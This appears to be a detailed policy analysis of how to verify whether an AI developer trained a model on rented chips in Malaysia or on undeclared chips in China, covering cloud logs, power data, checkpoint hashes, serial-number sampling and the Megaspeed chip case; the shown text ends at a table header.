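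In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but legislators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee now supported a set of chip restrictions. If the March text passed in December, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The text covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would probably not apply to a server already installed in Shanghai.

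Chinese cooperation is also unlikely. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that others could track H20 chips or turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors. After that dispute, even a Chinese company with licensed H200s might refuse to run location software, so a lack of replies from China would be weak evidence of smuggling. The checks will probably be more useful in Malaysia, where an operator that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips has a reason to cooperate.

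### Findings that separate the two explanations

A verifier should compare how likely each finding would be if the chips were inside the country with how likely it would be if the developer had rented them abroad.

| Finding | Undeclared chips at home | Overseas rental |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers of enough Blackwells at the developer's Chinese site, from before the run | Fits well | Fits poorly |
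| Several engineers independently describe the training cluster in China, with details that check out | Fits well | Fits poorly |
| The leased chips answer a nearby server throughout the run | Fits only if other chips did the training | Fits well |
| The developer's known Chinese sites have too little power | Fits only if there is another site | Fits well |
| The weights match Blackwell | Fits | Fits |
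| Export and delivery papers for Malaysia | Fits, if somebody moved the chips later | Fits |
| A busy data center in China | Fits | Fits, if it serves users or runs Huawei chips |
| A leased chip answers slowly or stops answering | Fits | Fits, if the network or the chip is at fault |

Even a confirmed cluster in China, like a well-matched lease, doesn't show where the developer trained its model, since the developer may have used it for something else. For example, a developer could use two thousand smuggled Blackwells in Hangzhou to serve users while training its next model on a rented cluster in Johor. To connect either cluster to the training run, the verifier needs evidence of what the developer was running on it at the time.

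No published evidence about any Chinese developer yet meets the standard of the first two rows. The evidence on DeepSeek comes closest, because The Information's six sources, the US official and the Financial Times's sources all placed its training in China, and no public report describes a foreign lease for it. Undeclared chips in China are probably the best explanation for its V4 models, with a probability of perhaps 70% after allowing for overlap between those sources. The figure should be a little lower for V4-Pro than for V4-Flash, because the reported eight-chip servers match V4-Pro's fingerprint less well. The Shanghai rack should hardly change the estimate for any developer until its user is identified.

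## The cloud records that tie a training run to rented chips

A developer can have a real lease on chips that are where the operator says they are, but train its model somewhere else. To rule that out, a verifier has to connect particular chips to particular published weights. Many of the necessary records already exist, because an operator has to bill its customers, keep their jobs apart and find broken servers.

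### Six links

Take the invented developer that released a model on 1 July 2026 after a 75-day run on 2,500 Blackwell chips, from 15 February to 30 April. Suppose it says the chips were in Johor. That is true only if all of these statements are true:

1. Chips with known serial numbers stood in the Johor building.
2. The operator assigned those chips to a tenant, for example a company in Kuala Lumpur.
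3. The tenant was working for the developer, the real user.
4. The tenant had the chips for the whole 75 days.
5. A large training job ran on them during that time.
6. That job produced the weights that the developer released.

A verifier can be fairly sure of each link and still be unsure of the whole claim. If the verifier is 90% sure of each of the six links, and errors at different links are unrelated, the probability that the whole claim is true is only 53%.

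Most research on cloud records deals with customers who want to hide a training run. A developer with undeclared chips at home instead wants to make it look as if rented chips did training that they didn't do. A good customer may also persuade the cloud operator to confirm a rental that never happened, and since the US rule of November 2026 the operator may prefer to deny a real one. A record is therefore most useful if somebody with different interests, such as a bank or the power company, holds another record that should match it.

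The table lists the main records. A job scheduler is the program that decides which servers run each job, and a checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training.

| Record | Who holds it | Link it supports | How it could be false | What would expose that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease and invoice | Operator, reseller, tenant | Tenant to site and dates | The parties backdated it, or the chips never arrived | Bank payments, delivery dates, allocation log |
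| Customer identity and ownership file | Operator or reseller | Tenant to real user | The tenant is a shell company with local directors | Company registries, source of the money, names on the administrator accounts |
| Chip allocation log | Operator | Serial number to site, tenant and time | The operator edited it, or the chips have since left | Serial numbers checked on site, repair records, the same chip assigned to two customers at once |
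| Job scheduler log | Operator, or the tenant if it runs its own software | Chips to job and time | The tenant edited it or ran a decoy job | Power use and internal traffic at the same hours |
| Power and utilization data | Operator; power company for the whole site | Job to real activity on the chips | Somebody replayed old readings, or the job was a decoy | An independent meter, electricity bills |
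| Network and storage log | Operator; telecoms company for the outside line | When data moved and when checkpoints appeared | Data travelled on drives, or the files were dummies | Hashes of the files, capacity of the line |
| Saved checkpoints | Tenant or developer | Job to released model | The developer copied them from another site or made them up later | Hashes recorded during the run, re-running parts of the training |

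Commercial paperwork is the easiest of these records to get and to fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks of export documents as low in effectiveness, partly because companies can forge the documents. It gives a medium rating to identity checks and to audits of the capacity that cloud providers assign to each customer. It classes those audits as novel, meaning nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

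### What an operator knows without reading customer data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examines what cloud companies record, drawing on their privacy policies and six interviews with providers. Providers already know what hardware each customer ordered and for how many hours. Customers can hardly falsify these figures, since they come from the provider's own systems. Many providers also log power draw, traffic between servers and how busy each chip is. A customer can distort those readings, but doing so usually makes the job slower or more expensive. Names, billing addresses and login locations are much easier to fake.

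An operator can collect all of this without opening a customer's files. It normally has no access to the code, the training data or the settings of a job, and Heim and colleagues conclude that providers can't currently verify these without looking at the customer's code or data. The operator can therefore help a good deal with the first five links, but the verifier needs the developer's help with the sixth.

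The operator knows less about customers who rent "bare metal", whole servers on which they install all the software themselves. It has trouble measuring how busy the chips are, and the scheduler log belongs to the tenant, but the operator still runs the network and the power supply. Tan adds that providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, although they have the technical means. If so, a verifier who asks in November for readings from February may find only invoices.

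Even invoices can be used to estimate how much computing a customer used, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours leased gives a ceiling, such as the 6.48 million chip-hours of the invented developer's lease. Measured activity gives a figure closer to actual use. If the chips were in use for only 30% of the lease, they supplied about 1.9 million chip-hours, less than half of what the run needed. Compute accounting can disprove a claim this way, but it can't show which model the chips were training.

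### From a serial number to a job

Even an honest developer may not know which chips it used. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, point out that cloud customers are told the chip model and region but can't inspect the chip. They propose a small program that customers can run on their own to measure how long each streaming multiprocessor (SM) takes to read from each part of the chip's memory. The resulting map of delays works as a fingerprint of that individual chip. On an RTX 5090, the map drifted by a median of 0.09 clock cycles over six hours at full load.

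If a developer saved such maps during training, an inspector could later measure the chips in Johor and look for matches. But the RTX 5090 is a consumer card, so someone would first have to show that the method works as well on data-center Blackwells. For a run that is already over, the verifier will probably have to rely on the operator's allocation log and an on-site check of serial numbers.

Breakdowns are a good test of whether the allocation and scheduler logs are real. The 504-chip cluster that Lablup described had 17 failures in 55 days. At that rate, 2,500 chips would have about 115 failures in 75 days. The scheduler log should show the job stopping each time and restarting from a checkpoint, sometimes with a spare server in place of the broken one. The operator's repair tickets should list the same servers on the same dates, and some failures may have led to warranty claims. A forger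 would have to either leave out the failures, which would look suspicious, or invent matching entries in several companies' files.

### Recognising a training job

Heim and colleagues use the term workload classification for working out what kind of job a customer is running. A large training job keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. Its servers exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little traffic outside. The activity of chips serving users usually varies more. Classifiers trained on data from a university computing cluster were about 95% accurate, but Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may be too high for reporting customers to a regulator.

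More recent work relies less on the operator's honesty. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a current probe to measure the power draw of a single H200, and separated training from serving and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The probe doesn't depend on the readings that a chip reports about itself, which someone can fake or replay.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training with only a power meter for the whole facility. It works because the repeated steps of training produce a regular pattern in the facility's power use. In simulations with at least two readings a second, the method detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of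 five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day.

These methods only work if someone took frequent readings during the run. For a past run, the electricity bill may be the only record left, but it can still rule out a site. A run on 2,500 Blackwell chips draws about 4.2 megawatts before cooling, or roughly 7.5 gigawatt-hours over 75 days. If the power company's meter shows that the entire site used only two gigawatt-hours in that period, the job can't have run there.

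The disguises that researchers have tested mostly make training look like something else. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), for example, covers 59 training jobs disguised as serving or as non-AI work. A developer making a false rental claim would simply run a real but useless training job on the rented chips. The power and network readings would be right because the chips really would be training. A full decoy would need as much computing as the run it stood in for, so few developers would rent chips just for this. But a company with thousands of idle chips on a five-year lease could do it at little extra cost.

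Power readings are also poor at identifying a particular job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) scored how closely the current drawn by chips resembled recordings of declared work. Hidden training, honest training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so the score did not distinguish them. Such readings can support the fifth link in the chain but add little to the sixth.

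### Who the tenant works for

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies renting out large amounts of computing power establish who their customers are and who owns them, as banks must. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number, the registered address and the names of directors, senior managers and board members. It would also identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it, and check the answers against government registries. If the customer passes capacity on to others, the provider would ask about them too.

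In the hard-drive case, such a file would probably have identified no owner beyond the Kuala Lumpur company's offshore parent. The 25% rule also has a gap, because five shareholders with 20% each all fall below the threshold. The provider would then have to find out who really makes the decisions, which company papers may not show.

Egan and Heim list warning signs that a provider can watch for after signing the contract. They include logins from a country of concern, large data transfers to or from it, unclear sources of money, and a customer that orders far more computing than its stated project needs. Each has an innocent explanation, and a customer can hide some of them. Tan notes, for example, that a virtual private network conceals where a user logs in from. If a reseller sits between the provider and the customer, the verifier also has to ask for the reseller's customer file.

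A tenant's payments and administrator accounts are harder to disguise than its directors. If the money for its cloud bills traces back to the developer's group, the tenant was probably acting for that group. Investigators can also compare the names of the administrators, who can start and stop jobs, with the developer's staff and the names listed on its technical reports. Proof that the tenant works for the developer still doesn't show which of the developer's models ran on the chips.

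### Why network traffic is weak evidence

A verifier might hope to see the finished model leaving Malaysia. But even a very large model is a small amount of data for a data center. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, crosses a line of one gigabit per second in about six hours:

2.8 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 22,400 seconds

The developer could spread the transfer over a week or send it through a server in another country. It could also avoid the network, as in the hard-drive case, where the engineers carried the data by plane.

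A transfer that does appear in the log isn't much better as evidence. If the data is encrypted, the operator sees only its size, so 2.8 terabytes leaving Johor in May could be a backup or a collection of videos. The same amount arriving could be a model the developer trained in China and wants to offer to customers in Southeast Asia.

Network traffic inside the building is more useful, because it can show whether the 2,500 chips worked as a single cluster. If the servers exchanged little data, they were probably serving users or running many small jobs.

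### Checkpoints recorded during training

The last link, from the job to the released model, depends on checkpoints. The final checkpoint of the main training won't match the released file, because later tuning changes the weights and the developer may convert them to a more compact number format. The verifier therefore also needs checkpoints from the tuning, and can then repeat any conversion and compare the result with the published file.

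A checkpoint that turns up after the release proves very little, since anyone can download the model and copy it to a server in Johor. The verifier needs evidence that the file existed before the release. A hash, a short number that a program calculates from a file, can provide it. Changing one weight changes the hash completely, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. A developer can give an outsider the hash in March, keep the weights secret and hand over the file in July. If the file's hash matches the one from March, that exact checkpoint existed in March.

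However, it could have existed in Hangzhou. The hash can prove the location only if it comes from the rented chips or the building they are in. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes having the chips produce the hash. At random moments, a chip's built-in control software would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory, hash it, and either store the hash on the chip or sign it and send it to a trusted server. The moments have to be random, or the developer could swap in other weights just beforehand.

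In Shavit's examples, each chip records a hash once every ten days on average. The invented run would leave about 18,750 hashes, and any single chip would have a 99.9% chance of holding at least one. An inspector could pick a few chips, ask the developer for the weights that produced their hashes, and check that those weights fit the sequence of checkpoints. The scheme needs special control software on the chips, so it can't help with a run that has already finished.

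More simply, an operator could use existing equipment to hash each large file when a tenant saves it. This works even on encrypted files if the developer later hands over the key. The developer might still train at home and copy the checkpoints to Johor, but the size of the files can make that difficult. A checkpoint that can be used to restart training also contains running averages for each weight, and in a common format it takes about 12 bytes per weight. For 2.8 trillion weights that is 34 terabytes, which would take about three days to copy over a one-gigabit line. If a new checkpoint appeared in the Johor storage every six hours, the servers there must have produced it, unless someone was flying in drives at the same rate. On a 100-gigabit line a copy would take only 45 minutes, so the timing would no longer show where the checkpoint was produced.

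If a developer used several sites one after another, hashes can link the sites' records. The last checkpoint saved at the first site should have the same hash as the one loaded at the second.

### Re-running parts of the training

A verifier also needs to know that the checkpoints come from real training and weren't made up afterwards. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. Shavit builds on an earlier method called proof of learning, which repeats only parts of the run. The developer keeps a training transcript of the settings, the seed, the data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps from the first to the second, and measures how close the result is to the recorded second checkpoint.

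The developer must not know in advance which segments the verifier will pick. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer first combines the hashes of many checkpoints into a single hash and publishes it. A random number generated afterwards, such as one from the next block of a public blockchain, determines which segments the verifier will repeat. The developer can then delete the other checkpoints, which matters when each one takes up 34 terabytes.

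If a fraction f of the segments is fake and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of picking at least one fake is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a tenth of the segments are fake, 30 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Suppose the invented run took 350,000 steps, about as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and each segment covers 100 steps. The checks would then repeat 0.9% of the training and use about 39,000 chip-hours. If only one segment in a hundred is fake, the chance of finding one falls to 26%. This lower chance hardly matters for a rental claim, because a developer hiding a domestic cluster has to account for a large share of the run.

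The comparison has to allow for the small differences that chips produce. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* (2024) notes that cheats can exploit this tolerance, and looks for extra information that a trainer could record to remove the differences. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* (2025) tested finished models on dozens of combinations of hardware and software. The same setup nearly always gave exactly the same results, while changes to the setup produced consistent differences. If large training jobs behave similarly, these differences could also allow the re-run to confirm the chip type.

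None of this shows where the training happened. A genuine run on smuggled B300s in Hangzhou would pass every one of these checks. Two additions could tie the transcript to Johor:

- **The pace of the checkpoints.** At 350,000 steps in 75 days, the job completed about 4,670 steps a day. A cluster of 256 chips would manage fewer than 500. If hashes recorded in Johor advance at the full rate, either the whole cluster was working there or the checkpoints came from outside.
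- **Samples of internal traffic.** Baker and colleagues suggest that devices which both sides have approved could log random samples of the data passing between servers. A verifier who re-ran the same steps could check whether they produced matching data. Since the devices sit on cables in the Johor building, a match would be very strong evidence that the training took place there.

A re-run requires the developer to expose its most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the need for access to code a major downside. Shavit proposes using a small cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside. The developer loads the real data and checkpoints there, the cluster compares them with the earlier hashes, and the verifier learns only whether the checks succeeded. Somebody would have to build and guard the cluster, which would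 need enough chips to hold the model.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that does most of the record-keeping and checking during the training run. At every step, it records a compact summary of the weights, signs it and chains it to the previous record. It occasionally repeats a step to check it. Anyone with the published weights can then compare them with the last record in the chain. On a model with two billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. V4-Pro has 800 times as many parameters, so those figures may not carry over. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on machines it controls, which is a big assumption when the developer has a strong reason to cheat.

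### Matching the seed

A much easier test may work for models whose seed an outsider can recover, as Unemployment Labs did for the six Blackwell models. A training job normally has a configuration file that lists its settings, including the seed. If a file saved in Johor in February lists the seed recovered from weights released in July, that job probably created the model's starting values.

No published proposal appears to use a seed match to link a cloud job to a released model, so this test is an inference. The closest is Shavit's suggestion that developers be required to generate starting weights from a short seed with a known generator, so that a verifier can confirm the weights are random. This requirement is meant to stop a developer from passing off a half-trained model as an untrained one.

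A matching seed is stronger evidence when few jobs use that seed. If a fifth of all jobs use 42, a match on 42 is five times as likely for the right job as for an unrelated one. That would raise the probability from 75%, the figure for a fitting lease, to about 94%, provided the file is genuine. A match on an unusual eight-digit seed would almost rule out coincidence.

The developer knows its own seed and can write it into a false file at any time, so the file needs a reliable date from before the release, such as one from a backup that the operator controls. Even then, a matching seed, like the hardware fingerprint, is no evidence about the months of training that followed.

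A mismatch would count against the claim, but the verifier should check the training code before relying on the mismatch. Some training programs add a number to the listed seed for each group of chips, so the seed in the file may not be the one that produced the weights.

### The smallest set of records

If the developer and the operator prepare for verification before training starts, four records can settle the case:

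1. The operator's chip allocation log for the whole run, with serial numbers that an inspector has sampled on site.
2. The scheduler log for the job, including its interruptions.
3. Hashes of checkpoints, recorded during training by the chips or by a device in the building that the developer doesn't control.
4. The training transcript, so that the verifier can re-run randomly chosen segments and follow the checkpoints to the released weights.

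The verifier doesn't need the lease, the invoice or the ownership file. If the developer's unpublished checkpoints were being created on the tenant's servers in March, the tenant was working for the developer, whoever its directors are. Power data isn't strictly necessary either, but it is an easy way to check the operator's logs when the verifier doubts the operator.

The third record will usually be missing for a run that is already over. The best substitutes are dated backups, storage logs, repair tickets and a configuration file with the right seed. If these all agree with the allocation log and the re-run succeeds, it would be reasonable to put the probability that the run used the rented chips at about 95%. The main remaining doubt is that the developer and the operator may have produced the records together afterwards.

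Disproving a particular rental takes much less evidence. One reliable record is enough if it shows that another customer had the chips in March, or that the building used too little electricity for the run. The developer could still have rented chips somewhere else, so the verifier would have to ask for its other leases before concluding that the run used chips at home.

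## Auditing the overseas data center

A lease for 2,500 accelerators in Johor can be genuine even though the building holds far fewer. The operator may have signed it before the servers arrived and then left them in boxes. It may have installed the chips and later sent them to another country, or sold the same machines to two customers at once. In all of these cases, an operator that keeps its own logs can make them match the lease, so someone has to inspect the chips in person.

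### Matching deliveries to the inventory

An auditor first needs to know how many chips should be in the building:

chips delivered − chips shipped out = chips installed + chips in storage

Suppose sellers delivered 3,100 chips to the Johor site and the operator has paperwork showing that it returned 60 for repair. The auditor should find 3,040. If 3,000 are in racks and 40 are in boxes, the count balances, but only the 3,000 in racks can support a claim about training.

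The delivery figure should come from the sellers, because an operator with missing chips can leave them off its own inventory. Nvidia's sales list won't be enough, since many of its chips reach data centers through server makers, which may have delivered more than once. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that Gigabyte believed it had made further, smaller shipments to the Malaysian customer that received the rack later traced to Shanghai. An auditor who had only the first invoice would have missed any others.

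### Sampling serial numbers

Checking every chip is slow and disturbs the operator's customers, so the auditor can check a random sample. Suppose the operator claims 2,500 chips and 250 of them are missing. The first chip the auditor picks from the list has a 2,250 in 2,500 chance of being present. If it is present, the next has a 2,249 in 2,499 chance, and so on. Multiplying the first 29 of these fractions gives the chance that all 29 chips are present, about 4.6%, so a sample of 29 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

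The same sample is much worse at finding small gaps:

| Missing from 2,500 | Chance that a sample of 29 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (10%) | 95% | 29 |
| 125 (5%) | 78% | 58 |
| 25 (1%) | 25% | About 280 |
| 1 | 1% | 2,375 |

A sample of 29 chips is usually enough to check a rental claim, because even if 25 chips were missing, the other 2,475 could still have done 99% of the training. An export-control agency might care a great deal about those 25 chips, and would need the larger sample.

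The auditor has to pick serial numbers from the list and then look for those chips. Picking chips from the racks and checking them against the list would never reveal a missing chip, although it can reveal chips that the operator borrowed for the visit. The auditor should also sample individual chips rather than whole servers. Opening four servers of eight chips each would cover 32 chips, but if a tenth of the servers were missing, the chance of selecting at least one missing server would be only about 34%.

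If the operator learns the sample in advance, the 95% chance of detection falls to almost nothing. On average, only three of the 29 sampled chips would be among the 250 missing, so the operator would only need to bring those back or find convincing substitutes. The operator should therefore hand over its full list before the auditor draws the sample, and the auditor should draw it on arrival. The auditor also can't rely on labels, because smugglers can copy them. Instead, the auditor can start each sampled server with trusted software, read the serial number from the chip itself and run a short calculation that a dummy could not perform.

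A single missing chip may be away for repair. If three were missing from a sample of 29, the estimated gap would be about 10%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, so the auditor would need a much larger sample or a full count.

### Power and the chip-hour balance

Next, the auditor compares the site's power use with what the operator claims the chips are doing. Training on 2,500 Blackwells should draw 4.2 megawatts, excluding cooling. If the meter showed two megawatts, about half the chips would be absent or idle. If only 250 were missing, the draw would fall by about 0.4 megawatts, which a change in the workload could easily hide.

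An auditor can also spot an implausible purchase before visiting by comparing the servers' power needs with the available capacity. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) applies this test to OBON, a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all the data centers in Thailand together have a few hundred. An auditor could reasonably ask to see the building on that basis, though the figures don't prove that the servers left Thailand.

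The last check is for chips that the operator sold more than once. Adding up every tenant's claimed use should satisfy:

total chip-hours of all tenants ≤ installed chips × hours available

With 3,000 installed chips, the Johor site could supply at most 5.4 million chip-hours over the 75 days from 15 February to 30 April. The developer claims 4.5 million. If a bank also claims 1,000 chips for the whole period, or 1.8 million chip-hours, the claims total 6.3 million, so at least 0.9 million chip-hours are false. Broken and spare servers make the real limit a little lower.

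The balance has to hold every day as well as over the whole period. If the bank claims 1,000 chips only in March, the total is about 5.24 million chip-hours, which is under the limit. But in March the two customers would have been using 3,500 chips in a building that had 3,000.

Where possible, the auditor should base this check on measured activity rather than contracts. Operators can lawfully promise the same chips to two customers if one has agreed to wait, so contracts can add up to more than the site can supply. The check also needs to cover every tenant, because two auditors who each examined one developer's claim could both approve the same 2,500 chips.

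### Megaspeed's purchases

The best-known attempt to count a rental company's chips concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, according to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes Megaspeed as the former 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

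From 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Grunewald writes that the company installed servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Under the US ownership rule, this arrangement was generally legal unless Megaspeed itself counted as a Chinese company. When New York Times reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China.

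Megaspeed's known leases give a rough idea of how many of these chips it could have run. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centres reassigned 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia from Megaspeed to another cloud company. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne is ending an 18-megawatt lease with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix. The two leases total 86.4 megawatts. At about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, typical of an H100 server, 136,000 chips would need about 177 megawatts, and Blackwells would need more.

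About half of the chips must therefore have been at other sites, in storage or somewhere else. Megaspeed did have other sites. For example, it rented space in an industrial estate in West Java, according to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The power figures justify an inspection, but they don't show that any chips went to China.

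### What the inspections found

The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) takes these dates from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments.

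Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that some of the equipment had still been in boxes and that Megaspeed had resisted letting Nvidia examine certain units (The News International, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*, 2026). The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* also mentions unopened Nvidia orders at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor.

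The chips may have been in boxes for an innocent reason. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for the region was due to begin, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which draws on Bloomberg. A company that bought so quickly could easily have had more chips than its finished data halls could hold. But boxed chips are also the easiest to move, and nobody could have been using them to train a model.

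Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia banned sales to it. Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that the company imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*), enough for seven training runs of 2,500 chips each. An auditor who assumed that deliveries had ended in June would have left all of these chips out of the chip inventory.

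The main finding is a gap of about 50,000 chips, which published accounts describe differently. Grunewald writes that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, at the US government's request, and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Stanciuc writes that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, its count was 50,000 too low.

According to Grunewald, Nvidia knew which chips to look for and couldn't find over a third of them, whereas according to Stanciuc, Nvidia's sales list itself was incomplete. If Nvidia used that list for its inspections, it could have found every chip on it and still missed 50,000 others. That might explain why Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything in the right place. A complete list from the server makers, with serial numbers, would have shown which account was right.

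After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang has said the company counted every one. Nvidia has not published the number or serial numbers of the chips it found in those warehouses. It told US officials it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia sold these chips and has an interest in finding them, so its count is weaker evidence than an independent count would be.

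Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary in early 2026 at the FBI's request. A senior Indonesian official, speaking anonymously, told Soeriaatmadja that police found server racks that seemed to be still packed, and no GPUs. The official said investigators believed that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and much of it then to China, possibly by private jet. The search findings are consistent with that account, but also with a site still waiting for its chips. If most of the hardware did go to Indonesia, the reported inventory of 86,000 chips is hard to reconcile with that unless much of the hardware stayed there or came back.

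The Information reported in November 2026, citing people familiar with a related Chinese company, that some of Megaspeed's chips were rented to Chinese customers from Southeast Asia and others were physically shipped to China. Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Grunewald notes that nobody knows how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases, so an auditor cannot add Megaspeed's 50,000 chips to the 240,000 or assume they are already included.

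Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Its claim about US inspections doesn't necessarily contradict Jensen Huang, who was describing resistance to Nvidia's inspectors. Megaspeed also says that Alice Huang left in August 2025, which would be before the November deliveries.

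The US put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that any took place. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation but had announced no charges by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). A department official told Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia.

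Given the public evidence about Megaspeed, a contract with the company is weak support for a rental claim unless it comes with serial numbers and dates, though the evidence isn't enough to conclude that Megaspeed diverted chips. Megaspeed had many chips abroad and real Chinese customers, so a developer that names it may well be telling the truth. But a verifier can't tell from the contract whether that developer's chips were among the disputed 50,000, which could have supplied 20 simultaneous runs of 2,500 chips each.

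### When rented chips move to China

Chips rented overseas can be moved and become undeclared domestic hardware within a few months. In March 2025 Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said investigators in a fraud case did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination for servers sent there from Singapore, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

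Suppose 2,500 Blackwell chips arrive in Johor in January 2026, and the invented developer rents them for its training run from 15 February to 30 April. In May the operator ships the chips to a data center in Shanghai, where the same developer uses them to train another model from June to August.

| Period | Where the chips are | What they explain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February to 30 April | Johor | The model released on 1 July, by overseas rental |
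| May | In transit | Nothing |
| June to August | Shanghai | The next model, by undeclared domestic hardware |

Both models could have the same hardware fingerprint because they used the same chips. The developer could honestly show the Johor lease for the July model and, if the lease ran for a year, falsely show it again for the next model. China's chip stock, counted by location, would rise by 2,500 in May, but Malaysia's register would still list the chips until someone corrected it.

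An audit on a single date can therefore mislead in either direction. An inspector who found everything in order in Johor in March might accept the rental as an explanation for both models, while one who visited in July would find an empty hall and might reject it for both. Without shipping dates, an inspector who found the serial numbers in Shanghai in July could infer little about where the chips were in March.

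Two visits during the run are much better than one. If an inspector samples the chips on 20 February and again on 25 April and finds them both times, the chips were probably in Johor for the 64 days in between, or 85% of the run. An operator could in theory send 35 racks away and bring them back, but the developer would lose weeks of training. The inspector has to draw a new sample for the second visit. Otherwise, the operator could keep the 29 chips from the first sample in Johor and ship the other 2,471 to Shanghai.

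The dates should also be unpredictable. Suppose an operator keeps the chips elsewhere for a third of the year. An inspector who visits on one random day has a 33% chance of finding them gone. With three visits the chance is 70%, and with seven it is 94%. If the operator knows the dates and can bring the chips back in time, more visits won't help much.

Location checks based on signal delay could cover the time between visits. IAPS suggests that a lasting change in a chip's usual reply time could prompt another inspection, although a change in the network can also alter the reply time. Nvidia has deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but Jensen Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it.

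Inspectors should visit during a run, because a later visit can't establish where the chips were at the time. If an inspector finds the right serial numbers in Johor in November, that shows only that the chips are there in November. For a run that has already finished, the verifier has to rely on the operator's records, or on an earlier inspection report if it lists serial numbers. A report that gives only a total could describe a different 2,500 chips.

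## Who can obtain the records

An operator in Johor has no general duty to show its logs to a foreign inspector, let alone an outside researcher, so someone has to compel it or give it an incentive. Even then, the verifier may get only part of what it needs, because the developer holds the checkpoints and the training transcript. A government with power over a Malaysian operator may have none over a developer in Shenzhen.

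| Who | Means | Records within reach | Main obstacle |
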